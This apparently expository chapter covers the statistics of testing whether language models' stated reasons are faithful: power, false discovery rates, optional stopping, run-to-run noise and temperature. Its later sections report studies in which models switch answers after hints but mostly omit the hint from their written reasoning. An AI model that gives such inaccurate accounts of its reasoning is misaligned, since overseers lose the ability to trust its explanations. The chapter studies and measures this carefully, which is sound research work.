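A gap must be at least 50 points to be significant, so every significant fall in this experiment overstates the true fall of 20 points by a factor of at least 2.5. The average significant fall is 62 points, about three times the true fall. A tester lucky enough to detect the effect will therefore think the certificate accounts for nearly all of the 70 points, and will conclude "mainly because of the certificate" when "partly" is correct.

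In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a *Type M* (magnitude) error, and they call a significant result in the wrong direction a *Type S* (sign) error. They calculate both for normally distributed estimates. At 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and Type S errors become common below about 10%. In the certificate example, exaggeration is a much greater danger than a Type S error, since fewer than 1% of significant results have the wrong sign.

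Their main example is a study reporting that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters (56%, compared with 48% for other parents). The 8-point difference was statistically significant, but known influences on the sex ratio rarely exceed a point or two, and the study's standard error was 3.3 points. If the true difference were 1 point, significant results from such a study would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

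The same thing happens in real data. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* drew small samples from a larger set of brain recordings. With 30 participants, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant differences were more than five times as large as in the full data.

Gelman and Carlin also warn against planning a study around an effect estimated in a small earlier one. Suppose the certificate test happens to give 8 yeses in 10 runs on one prompt and 2 in 10 on the other. If the tester takes 80% and 20% as the true rates, the sample-size formula gives 7 runs per prompt for a replication. That is fewer than in the test that produced the exaggerated effect, and the replication will almost certainly fail. The tester should instead plan for the smallest shift that the rationale implies.

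*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that instead of calculating these errors, researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect and report the *critical effect size*, the smallest observed effect that could have been significant. In the certificate example that is 50 points, so a reader can see that the test could not have measured a 20-point shift. Lakens (2025) reports that Gelman would not use the error calculations in practice either and considers their value mainly rhetorical. For tests of rationales, the critical effect size is probably more practical because it doesn't require a guess about the true shift.

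### How many confirmations are false

Someone reading a list of confirmed rationales wants to know how many of them are wrong. The significance level does not answer this, because it describes only what happens when an edit has no effect. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that the answer also depends on power and on how many of the tested claims were true to begin with. If π is the share of tested reasons that are real and α is the chance that a reason with no effect is confirmed, then

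false share of confirmations = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π].

Suppose a tester examines 1,000 reasons with α set at 5%. Half of the reasons are real and, for simplicity, the other half have no effect.

| | 15% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Real reasons confirmed | 75 | 400 |
| Real reasons not confirmed | 425 | 100 |
| Reasons without effect confirmed | 25 | 25 |
| Reasons without effect not confirmed | 475 | 475 |
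| False share of confirmations | 25% | 6% |

Both columns have the same number of false confirmations, but these make up a larger share of the total when power is low because there are far fewer true ones. If the tester uses a two-sided test but accepts only shifts in the predicted direction, α falls to 2.5%, and the share of confirmations that are false at 15% power falls to 14%.

Treating "not significant" as "refuted" causes worse errors. At 15% power, this rejects 425 of the 500 real reasons. Of all 900 rejected reasons, 47% are real, barely less than the 50% that were real before the test. Even at 80% power, 17% of the rejected reasons are real. A researcher who used small tests in this way could conclude that a model nearly always misreports its reasons, when half of them were correct.

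The share of confirmations that are false also depends heavily on where the reasons come from, and higher power cannot fully make up for poor candidates. If an automated system proposes many speculative explanations and only one in ten is real, 75% of confirmations are false at 15% power and 36% at 80% power.

Ioannidis adds a term for bias, meaning choices in design, analysis or reporting that turn a negative result into a positive one. For example, a tester might reword the edit after a disappointing result or adopt a looser definition of the behavior. If this happens in 10% of the tests that would otherwise have come out negative, the share of positive results that are false, at 80% power and even odds, rises from 6% to 15%, and more runs will not remove the bias.

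### The cost of supporting "no change"

A tester needs even more care when the rationale predicts that an edit will do nothing. The estimated shift then has to be far enough from both ends of the equivalence margin. If the behavior rate is p on both prompts and the margin is m in either direction, the number of runs on each prompt for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

The 1.645 comes from the two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The second number is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the estimate can be too high or too low, so each kind of miss can account for only half of the 20% failure rate.

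With a behavior rate of 50% and a margin of 15 points, the formula gives 191 runs per prompt. A 10-point margin takes 429, and a 5-point margin takes 1,713. Detecting a 15-point shift, from 57.5% to 42.5%, takes about 171 runs per prompt. Supporting "no change" therefore takes only slightly more runs than detecting a shift as large as the margin. It seems to take many more in practice because people who claim that a factor played no part usually want a narrow margin.

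In the earlier example about age, the observed rate was exactly 70% at both ages over 1,000 runs each, and the claim that age played no part passed with a 5-point margin. But the observed rates will rarely be identical, even if the true ones are. With both true rates at 70%, the claim would pass only about 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,440 runs at each age.

The calculation also assumes that the true shift is zero. If the edit has a true effect of 5 points, which the tester would still consider negligible, that effect is only 10 points from the 15-point margin. The number of runs needed then rises from 191 to about 310.

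### Testing five reasons at once

Models often give several reasons for one decision. If the tester checks five reasons with independent tests at the 5% level and none has an effect, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23% (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017, *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*). With ten reasons it is 40%. A report that mentions only the reason that passed would be badly misleading.

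The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five reasons has to pass at 1%, which keeps the chance of any false confirmation at or below 5%. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* warns that the correction is stricter than necessary and makes false negatives more common. In the certificate example, the correction would lower the power of 91 runs on each prompt from 80% to 59%. The tester would need 135 runs on each prompt to get back to 80%.

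Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false results among those declared significant. For each reason, the tester computes a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the edit has no effect. The tester sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 5% divided by K. The tester then declares a shift for the reason with that p-value and for all those before it.

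Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.40. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four reasons pass. Only the first would pass with the Bonferroni correction. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* recommends considering false-discovery control when a large share of the tested effects are probably real. This fits a model that lists the factors it considered, since most of them may have had some influence. The Bonferroni correction seems more appropriate if any single confirmed reason will be enough to accuse an employer of discrimination.

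Five tests of one decision are usually not independent, because the tester compares all five edits with the same runs on the original prompt. With 91 runs per prompt, sharing this baseline reduces the total from 910 runs to 546. But if the baseline rate comes out too high by chance, all five edits will appear to lower it. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests are dependent, but the Benjamini–Hochberg method is not guaranteed to work for every kind of dependence. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli method is guaranteed to work, and for five tests it divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 2.28.

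### Adding runs until the result is significant

A run takes seconds and often costs less than a cent, so a tester with a nearly significant result will be tempted to do a few more. Each additional look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which researchers start with 10 observations and add 10 more after each non-significant result, looking at the data up to five times. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to as much as 14.3%. An article in the James Lind Library reports that McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks raise it to nearly 20%. *Big little lies* notes that someone who could keep adding data forever would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

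Wanting to look early is still reasonable, since a large shift can become obvious long before the planned end. One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter significance level at each. In McPherson's scenario, a level of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, developed a test for two rates that the tester can use without planning when or how often to check the results. The tester keeps a running total that starts at 1, collects results in blocks, for example one run on each prompt, and multiplies the total by a factor after each block. For the certificate, the factor can be the probability of the pair of answers if the rates are 70% and 50%, divided by its probability if both are 60%.

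| Original, then edited | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 0.35 / 0.24 | 1.46 |
| yes, yes | 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.97 |
| no, no | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.94 |
| no, yes | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.63 |

If the edit has no effect, the expected factor is at most 1, whatever the common rate is. The running total then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and has no edge over the casino. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The tester can therefore check the total after every pair and declare a shift as soon as it reaches 20, while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%.

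If the rates really are 70% and 50%, this takes between 70 and 80 pairs on average, although some tests will take much longer. A fixed test with 91 runs on each prompt uses slightly more runs and still misses the shift one time in five. If the tester guesses the rates wrongly when choosing the factors, the guarantee against false positives still holds, but detecting a real shift will usually take longer.

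Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only if the number of queries is fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each new result, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) provides such sequences for the difference between two rates. The tester can then compare the interval with the effect threshold after every pair of runs and stop once the whole interval lies above or below it. Because they allow the tester to stop at any time, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones with the same number of runs.

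Bayesian intervals do not depend on the stopping rule in the same way, because they condition on the observed data. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* reports that statisticians generally regard optional stopping as less of a problem for Bayesian intervals, although some disagree. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses these intervals in a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a model once the interval for its score is narrow enough. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten runs per question, the tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores very little.

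A tester with a single prompt should not expect such savings, because Pilditch's scores pool answers to many questions. The trials aimed for a 97% interval 5 points wide. Estimating one behavior rate near 50% that precisely would take almost 1,900 runs. The interval narrows much sooner for rare behaviors, but stopping early is riskier because the behavior may not have appeared yet. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether it is narrow enough to stop.

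## How often answers change when the prompt does not

The number of runs a test needs depends on how much the model's answers vary on an unchanged prompt. If they never varied, one run before editing the prompt and one after would be enough. The *self-disagreement rate* is how often two runs on the same prompt give different answers. For a yes-or-no behavior with rate p, it equals 2p(1 − p), since the runs can be yes then no, or no then yes. It is zero for a behavior that always or never occurs, 18% for one that occurs in 90% of runs, and 50% for one that occurs in half of them.

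### Sixteen patients, ten runs each

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this rate for language models that make a series of decisions about a patient. Their program, FairMedAgent, is meant for fairness audits, in which an auditor changes only one detail about the patient, such as race or insurance, and counts how often the model's decisions change. The researchers wanted to know how many of those decisions would have changed without the edit. Their arithmetic applies to any comparison of answers before and after an edit, including rationale consistency tests.

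The researchers wrote 16 fictional cases, some clear and some borderline. In each run the model judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, reassessed the patient after seeing the results, prescribed treatment and wrote up the visit. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions per run and ran every case ten times without changing anything. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so 16 cases and six decisions give 4,320 comparisons. For the main model, which identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decisions differed in 374 comparisons, or 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%). Later prompts in a run included the model's own earlier decisions, so an early difference could cause others.

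| Decision | Self-disagreement, main model | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 0% to 6% |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2.5% | 1% to 11% |
| Refer to a specialist or service | 7.5% | 0% to 44% |
| Rate the case as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0% to 44% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 3% to 31% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% | 10% to 20% |

The prompt gave no criteria for when to advise caution with controlled drugs. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate for that decision may be partly due to an unclear question, because the model could interpret it differently from run to run. A tester who loosely defines the behavior being tested can create the same kind of noise.

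Very few individual decisions had a disagreement rate near the average of 8.7%. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed, though ten unanimous runs do not rule out some noise. All the disagreement came from the other 21, where about 40% of pairs of runs differed. A tester who examines one decision will therefore usually find either very little noise or almost as much as a yes-or-no answer can have.

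The number of cases also affects the results. An earlier version of the study used only four cases and gave a rate of 13.6%, and two of the six decisions appeared never to vary. With sixteen cases, every decision varied at least occasionally.

Over all six decisions, the share of pairs in which a model gave different answers to the same prompt ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3-4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, among six models. These are the two smallest models whose size is public, so size does not explain the difference. Each model ran at its own default settings, which may account for some of it. The models also differed in which decisions were least stable. Mistral 7B's answers about referrals never differed within a pair, whereas Phi-3 Mini's differed in 44% of pairs. A tester therefore can't assume that a rate measured for one model or question applies to another.

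### Voting over several runs

Running the model several times and taking the majority answer can reduce the noise. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority of five runs, self-disagreement in the main model fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a relative reduction of 39% (interval 18% to 64%).

Majority voting helps most when there is already little noise. If the behavior rate is 90%, the majority of five runs is yes 99% of the time, and self-disagreement falls from 18% to under 2%. At a rate of 60% it falls only from 48% to 43%, and at 50% it doesn't fall at all. Much of the disagreement in the study came from decisions near 50%, so majority voting over five runs still left more than half of it.

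Taking a majority vote over five runs also changes what the test measures. If the behavior rate falls from 70% to 50% in single runs, it falls from 84% to 50% in majority votes, but a fall from 20% to 10% becomes a fall from about 6% to 1%. With a 10-point threshold, the tester would overstate the first shift and miss the second. Unless the deployed system itself takes a vote, it is better to count the five runs separately and estimate the behavior rate from them.

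### What an edit adds to the flip rate

Suppose the behavior rate is p₀ on the original prompt and p₁ on the edited one. A flip is a yes followed by a no or a no followed by a yes, so with independent runs its probability is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁.

The self-disagreement rates of the two prompts are 2p₀(1 − p₀) and 2p₁(1 − p₁), and their average is p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁². Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is the square of the shift. Therefore

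flip rate = average self-disagreement rate + (p₁ − p₀)².

If the edit has no effect, the flip rate equals the self-disagreement rate. An effect raises it by only the square of the shift, so a shift of 10 points (0.1) adds 1 point (0.01) to the flip rate, and a shift of 30 points adds 9.

| Behavior rate, before and after | Self-disagreement, original prompt | Average for both prompts | Square of the shift | Flip rate |
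|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, then 45% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1 point | 50.5% |
| 65%, then 35% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9 points | 54.5% |
| 70%, then 50% | 42% | 46% | 4 points | 50% |
| 30%, then 10% | 42% | 30% | 4 points | 34% |
| 50%, then 0% | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 50% |

An edit can therefore have an effect even when the flip rate is close to the self-disagreement rate. In the first row, the two rates differ by one percentage point, although the edit lowered the behavior rate by 10 points.

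The comparison gets worse if the tester measures self-disagreement only on the original prompt. In the fourth row, the edit makes the behavior rarer and the model more consistent, so flips are less common than disagreements between two runs on the original. In the last row, the edit eliminates a behavior that occurred half the time, yet the flip rate equals the self-disagreement rate on the original prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise measuring self-disagreement on both prompts to avoid this error.

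Detecting small effects by counting flips also takes many more runs than comparing rates. By the sample-size formula, a tester who compares the two rates needs 389 runs on each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 45%. A tester who only counts flips has to distinguish a flip rate of 50.5% from a self-disagreement rate of 49.5%, which takes about 19,600 pairs of runs even if the self-disagreement rate is known exactly. For a fall from 65% to 35%, counting flips takes about 240 pairs, compared with 40 runs on each prompt for comparing rates.

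Most of this loss comes from ignoring the direction of the flips. When the rate of yes answers falls from 55% to 45%, about 30% of pairs flip from yes to no and 20% from no to yes. The total flip rate of about 50% looks like noise, but the difference between the two figures is the 10-point shift. The same arithmetic applies when experimenters add a hint to a prompt and count changed answers. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a paired test of direction when there are many cases.

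Their own pilot shows how easily an auditor could mistake sampling noise for bias. It used four cases with one run for each patient description, which gave 24 decisions to compare. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions relative to the reference description, while repeating the reference description changed 5. With only four cases, this small difference is not evidence of either bias or fairness.

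The repeated prompts were not quite identical, because the model had declined the first request to prescribe for the reference patients and the researchers reissued it with extra wording. Two of the six decisions depended on that step, and some of the five changes may have come from the wording instead of chance. The researchers discarded the comparisons for those two decisions and excluded the pilot from their estimates of self-disagreement.

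### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the noise. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models at this setting on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They fixed the random seed and ran every set ten times. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 points between runs on some sets.

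Agreement on individual questions is more relevant to a rationale consistency test. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions about following directions, but only 50% of the college mathematics questions. On each of the other mathematics questions, at least one run differed, so at least 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagreed. The self-disagreement rate across all the mathematics questions was therefore at least 10%, higher than the 8.7% that Bellibatlu and colleagues found with ordinary sampling on clinical cases.

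These are old models, but the rounding differences behind the variation can affect any model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit format, which has no number between 1 and about 1.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round the total up to about 1.008, but adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change it.

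The order of the additions depends on both the hardware and the other requests in the batch. Testers using a hosted service usually can't see or control either. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same preceding text, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so the decoder chose "have" instead, and the answers diverged from there. This is more likely to happen in a longer answer. In Atil and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote more words also tended to be less stable.

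Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is small and writes out long reasoning. In the 16-bit format, its accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the configurations. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation in the 16-bit format was only about 1 point, partly because differences on individual problems average out.

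A tester who runs the model on their own computer can avoid most of this variation. Atil and colleagues got identical results from Llama-3-8B when they ran it on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations. In the clinical study, self-disagreement at temperature zero was zero for three of the four local models and fell from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. For gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a commercial service, self-disagreement fell from 10% at temperature 1 to about 2%. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that others have built slower software whose results do not depend on batch size.

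The companies did not promise identical answers. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google described its outputs at temperature zero as mostly deterministic, Anthropic recommended comparing several samples, and OpenAI advised setting a seed to reduce the variation further. The paper also says that small differences compound over the turns of a conversation, so tests of long conversations need more caution than tests of single answers.

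### How temperature can reverse a verdict

Even without noise, a test at temperature zero would detect only changes in the most common answer, so it can give the wrong verdict about a model that normally runs at another temperature. For a one-token answer, the log-odds of yes are g/T, where g is the score of yes minus the score of no, so the behavior rate is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

Suppose that removing a certificate from an application lowers g from 1 to 0.2, and that removing a line about a hobby from another application lowers it from 0.1 to −0.1. The certificate had four times as much effect on the scores as the hobby line. The table shows the rate of yes before and after each edit.

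| Temperature | Certificate removed (g from 1 to 0.2) | Fall | Hobby removed (g from 0.1 to −0.1) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73%, then 55% | 18 points | 52%, then 48% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 88%, then 60% | 28 points | 55%, then 45% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | nearly 100%, then 88% | 12 points | 73%, then 27% | 46 points |
| 0 | 100%, then 100% | none | 100%, then 0% | 100 points |

With an effect threshold of 20 points and many runs, a tester would reject the certificate as a reason at temperature 1, confirm it at 0.5 and reject it again at 0.1. As the temperature falls, the shift first grows because a lower temperature magnifies the difference between the scores, then shrinks because both rates approach 100%.

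The hobby has little influence at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it appears to decide the outcome, because the edit moves g from just above zero to just below it. A tester who used only temperature 0 would conclude that the hobby mattered and the certificate did not.

Such reversals happen when the two options are nearly tied, which is also when rounding has the most influence. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the difference in log-odds between "know" and "have" changed by about 0.12 with no edit to the prompt, more than half the effect of removing the hobby. Even a complete reversal at temperature zero can therefore be due to the server, so the tester should repeat both prompts several times, preferably alternating between them.

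A test should use the same temperature as the system whose behavior the rationale explains. If an employer screens applicants with a model at temperature 0.7, the tester should run it at 0.7 too. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the same advice for fairness audits, because a test at temperature zero examines a different decision rule from the one a sampling system follows. For measuring accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero.

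If nobody knows which temperature produced the original answer, the tester can run the test at two or three plausible settings and report all the verdicts. Results at one temperature usually don't predict results at another, because the formula covers only one-token answers and a model that reasons before answering may reason differently at different temperatures.

Testers cannot set the temperature on some models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times on GPT-5 for this reason. The share of successful outputs was always close to 96%, but for 10 of the 43 requirements the number of valid test cases differed between runs. Individual results can vary even when the average is stable, so a provider's claim of consistent overall performance is little evidence that any single rationale is stable.

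### Published tests at different temperatures

A model can also explain its answer by describing an altered input that would have led to a different answer. For instance, a model that rejects a loan application might write that it would have approved it if the applicant's income had been higher. Researchers call this a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*. The explanation is *valid* if the model gives that different answer when it receives the altered input in a new conversation.

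Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested models' counterfactual explanations at temperatures 0 and 0.5 and found that the models' answers often contradicted them. The share of valid explanations was generally similar at the two temperatures, except for Llama models on DiscrimEval, a dataset of hypothetical decisions about people, and FolkTexts, which draws on census data. Similar averages support the general conclusion, but they do not show that the same explanations were valid at both temperatures, because some could have become valid while others became invalid.

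In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how large the alterations were. Seven models had to predict, for example, whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. When asked for any alteration that would change the prediction, the models gave a valid one 97% of the time on this task, but it was often much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such alteration, they usually changed too little, and only 36% of their alterations changed the prediction.

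Most of the models ran at temperature zero, but OpenAI's o3 had a fixed temperature of 1. The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the test at temperature 1. This check mattered because a small alteration leaves the input close to the point where the model changes its prediction. Answers vary most there, so some of the failures could have been due to chance.

To find out how many, they wrote 50 versions of the income prompt and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them at temperature 1. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around that point, and 91.4% of the failed explanations failed with every version. Noise can therefore explain only a small part of that model's failures. The other 8.6% worked with at least one version, so a single comparison could have shown them either working or failing.

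Differences in temperature between models are harder to deal with. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), eight models answered questions while reading a document that contradicted the correct answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature 1 because its extended thinking mode requires it, and the version without thinking used the same setting for comparability. DeepSeek R1 ran at its default temperature and the other five models at zero. Lower confidence was associated with following the false document in the six models other than Claude, but the two had almost no overall relationship in either version of Claude.

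Jeripity Venkata tested whether temperature explained Claude's result by rerunning GPT-4o at temperature 1 on the questions about obscure subjects. The correlation between GPT-4o's confidence and its decisions was −0.735, compared with −0.726 at temperature 0. This makes temperature a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because Claude might respond to temperature differently.

Jeripity Venkata also examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. The written reasoning was almost as similar in these cases as when the answers agreed, which suggests that the reasoning had little to do with the decision. But 17 of the 71 cases came from Claude at temperature 1, with one run on each prompt. Some of those answers may have changed by chance, in which case similar reasoning would be unsurprising. Repeated runs would show how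 many changed this way, but Jeripity Venkata did not collect them.

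## Experiments that compare one answer before with one answer after

Many experiments on models' explanations run the original prompt once and the edited prompt once. The certificate test removes a factor that the model cited. Researchers can also add something to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation *unsound* if it cites factors that did not influence the answer and *incomplete* if it omits factors that did. Removing the certificate tests for unsoundness, and adding a factor tests for incompleteness.

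Chance flips in the answer have opposite effects in these two tests. When a tester removes the certificate, a chance flip can make a false reason look true. When a tester adds something that the explanation doesn't mention, a chance flip makes the test count the explanation as unfaithful, even though it correctly implies that the addition made no difference.

### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *counterfactual test*. The researchers trained small language models to give an answer and a short explanation. In one task, the model had to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the first sentence left the second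 open, and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The explanation counted as unfaithful because it did not mention the word "blue", which had changed the answer.

In symbols, x is the original input, x′ is the same input with a set of words W inserted, and f(x) is the model's answer to x. The explanation given for x′ is unfaithful if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the explanation mentions nothing in W. The researchers checked for mentions by matching words, then read 800 explanations and found none that paraphrased the inserted word.

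The researchers tried 16 insertions for each input, with four candidate words at each of four positions. One method used random adjectives and adverbs, and another used a model trained to suggest words that would change the answer. Random words changed the answer for 34% to 52% of inputs, depending on the model and task, and the trained model's words did so for 47% to 60%. Using both methods together, the researchers found an unfaithful explanation for 31% to 59% of inputs.

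These percentages depend heavily on the number of tries. If a single random word changed the answer only about 3% to 5% of the time, sixteen independent tries would still change it at least once for 34% to 52% of inputs. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more insertions could raise the percentages, and warn against reading the results as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

The definition also treats f(x) as a fixed answer. If a model gives its usual answer in 95% of runs and no insertion has any effect, at least one of 16 edited prompts will still get a different answer 56% of the time. When this happens, the explanation will rarely mention the inserted word, because the word had no effect, so the test will nearly always count the explanation as unfaithful.

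Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, inserting a word can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might only shift the model's focus to another part of the input. They expect such cases to be rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway because inserting it changed the answer. This argument is reasonable for a word like "blue" but less convincing for a random adverb, since the same reasoning would require an explanation to mention a missing comma if the answer depended on it.

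Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, applied the test to four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They made 20 random insertions in each input and always took the top-scoring token. They then divided the number of unfaithful explanations by the number of changed answers, which gave an average rate of 54.8%. Because the rate is a share of changed answers, extra insertions do not automatically raise it, but answers that change by chance still do. If a fifth of the changed answers were unrelated to the inserted word and none of their explanations mentioned it, the rate among the remaining answers would be about 44%. A later version of the test correlates mentions of the inserted word with the size of the shift in the model's prediction, instead of recording only whether the answer changed.

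### Adding a hint

Hint experiments add text to the question that is more likely to influence the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), a model answers a multiple-choice exam question, then gets the same question with a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switched from another option to B. A second model then checks the reasoning for an acknowledgment that the cue influenced the answer. Merely repeating the professor's opinion does not count.

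In one example, the question was which culture had once been known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the cue and switched to the Hohokam when the professor favored them. One response mentioned deferring to the professor, while another just stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, mentioned the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

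Chua and Evans also measured how often answers changed without a cue. When they put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" before each question, around 1% to 5% of answers changed, even though the models ran at temperature zero. With the cues, the reasoning models typically changed 10% to 30% of their answers. The two rates are closer for some combinations of model and cue. In the table, "earlier answer" means that the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it.

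| Model and cue | Switched to the cued answer | Switched after the neutral phrase | Admitted the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, professor | 18.7% | 1.3% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, professor | 15.4% | 4.0% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, earlier answer | 25.0% | 4.0% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, professor | 8.1% | 1.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, earlier answer | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0% |

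If chance switches are as common with a cue as with the neutral phrase, they can account for at most 7% of R1's switches toward the professor's answer, but up to 64% of Gemini's switches toward the earlier answer. Gemini's likely share is smaller, because a chance switch can land on any of the three other options. But the margins of error for 2.2% and 1.4% overlap, so it is unclear whether the earlier answer influenced Gemini at all, and the fact that Gemini never mentioned any influence is weak evidence of concealment.

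A neutral phrase is a better control than an unchanged prompt because it also shows how sensitive the model is to trivial edits. But some of the cues were long arguments or sets of worked examples, and irrelevant text of that length might change more answers than a four-word phrase does.

### Estimating how many switches are due to chance

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025, which Yanda Chen and colleagues report in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time when it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The paper's score includes a correction for chance, which Luo and colleagues restate as

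score = min(F/α, 1),

where F is the share of switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint, and α corrects for answers that switched by chance.

The correction assumes that chance switches land evenly on the available options. Suppose that each question has n options and that the model's first answer was not the hinted one. Let p be the share of questions on which the model then moves to the hinted option, and q the share on which it moves to some other option. The hint doesn't recommend any of those n − 2 other options, so the moves to them are presumably due to chance. Each attracts q/(n − 2) on average, and the hinted option should attract the same share by chance. The share of switches that the hint caused is therefore

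α = 1 − q / [(n − 2)p].

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two options on 60. Chance should account for about 30 of the 200 switches, so α is 170/200, or 0.85. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning in 51 of the 200 cases, F is 25.5% and the corrected score is 30%.

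Dividing by α also assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint when the switch was due to chance. If it sometimes does, the corrected score will be too high. Another error may lower the score, because a hint can draw unstable answers that would otherwise have gone to another option. That makes q too small, so the correction underestimates chance.

The formula does not work for questions with only two options, such as whether a sentence is plausible or implausible, because there is no third option to count. For these questions, the tester has to run the prompt without the hint several times.

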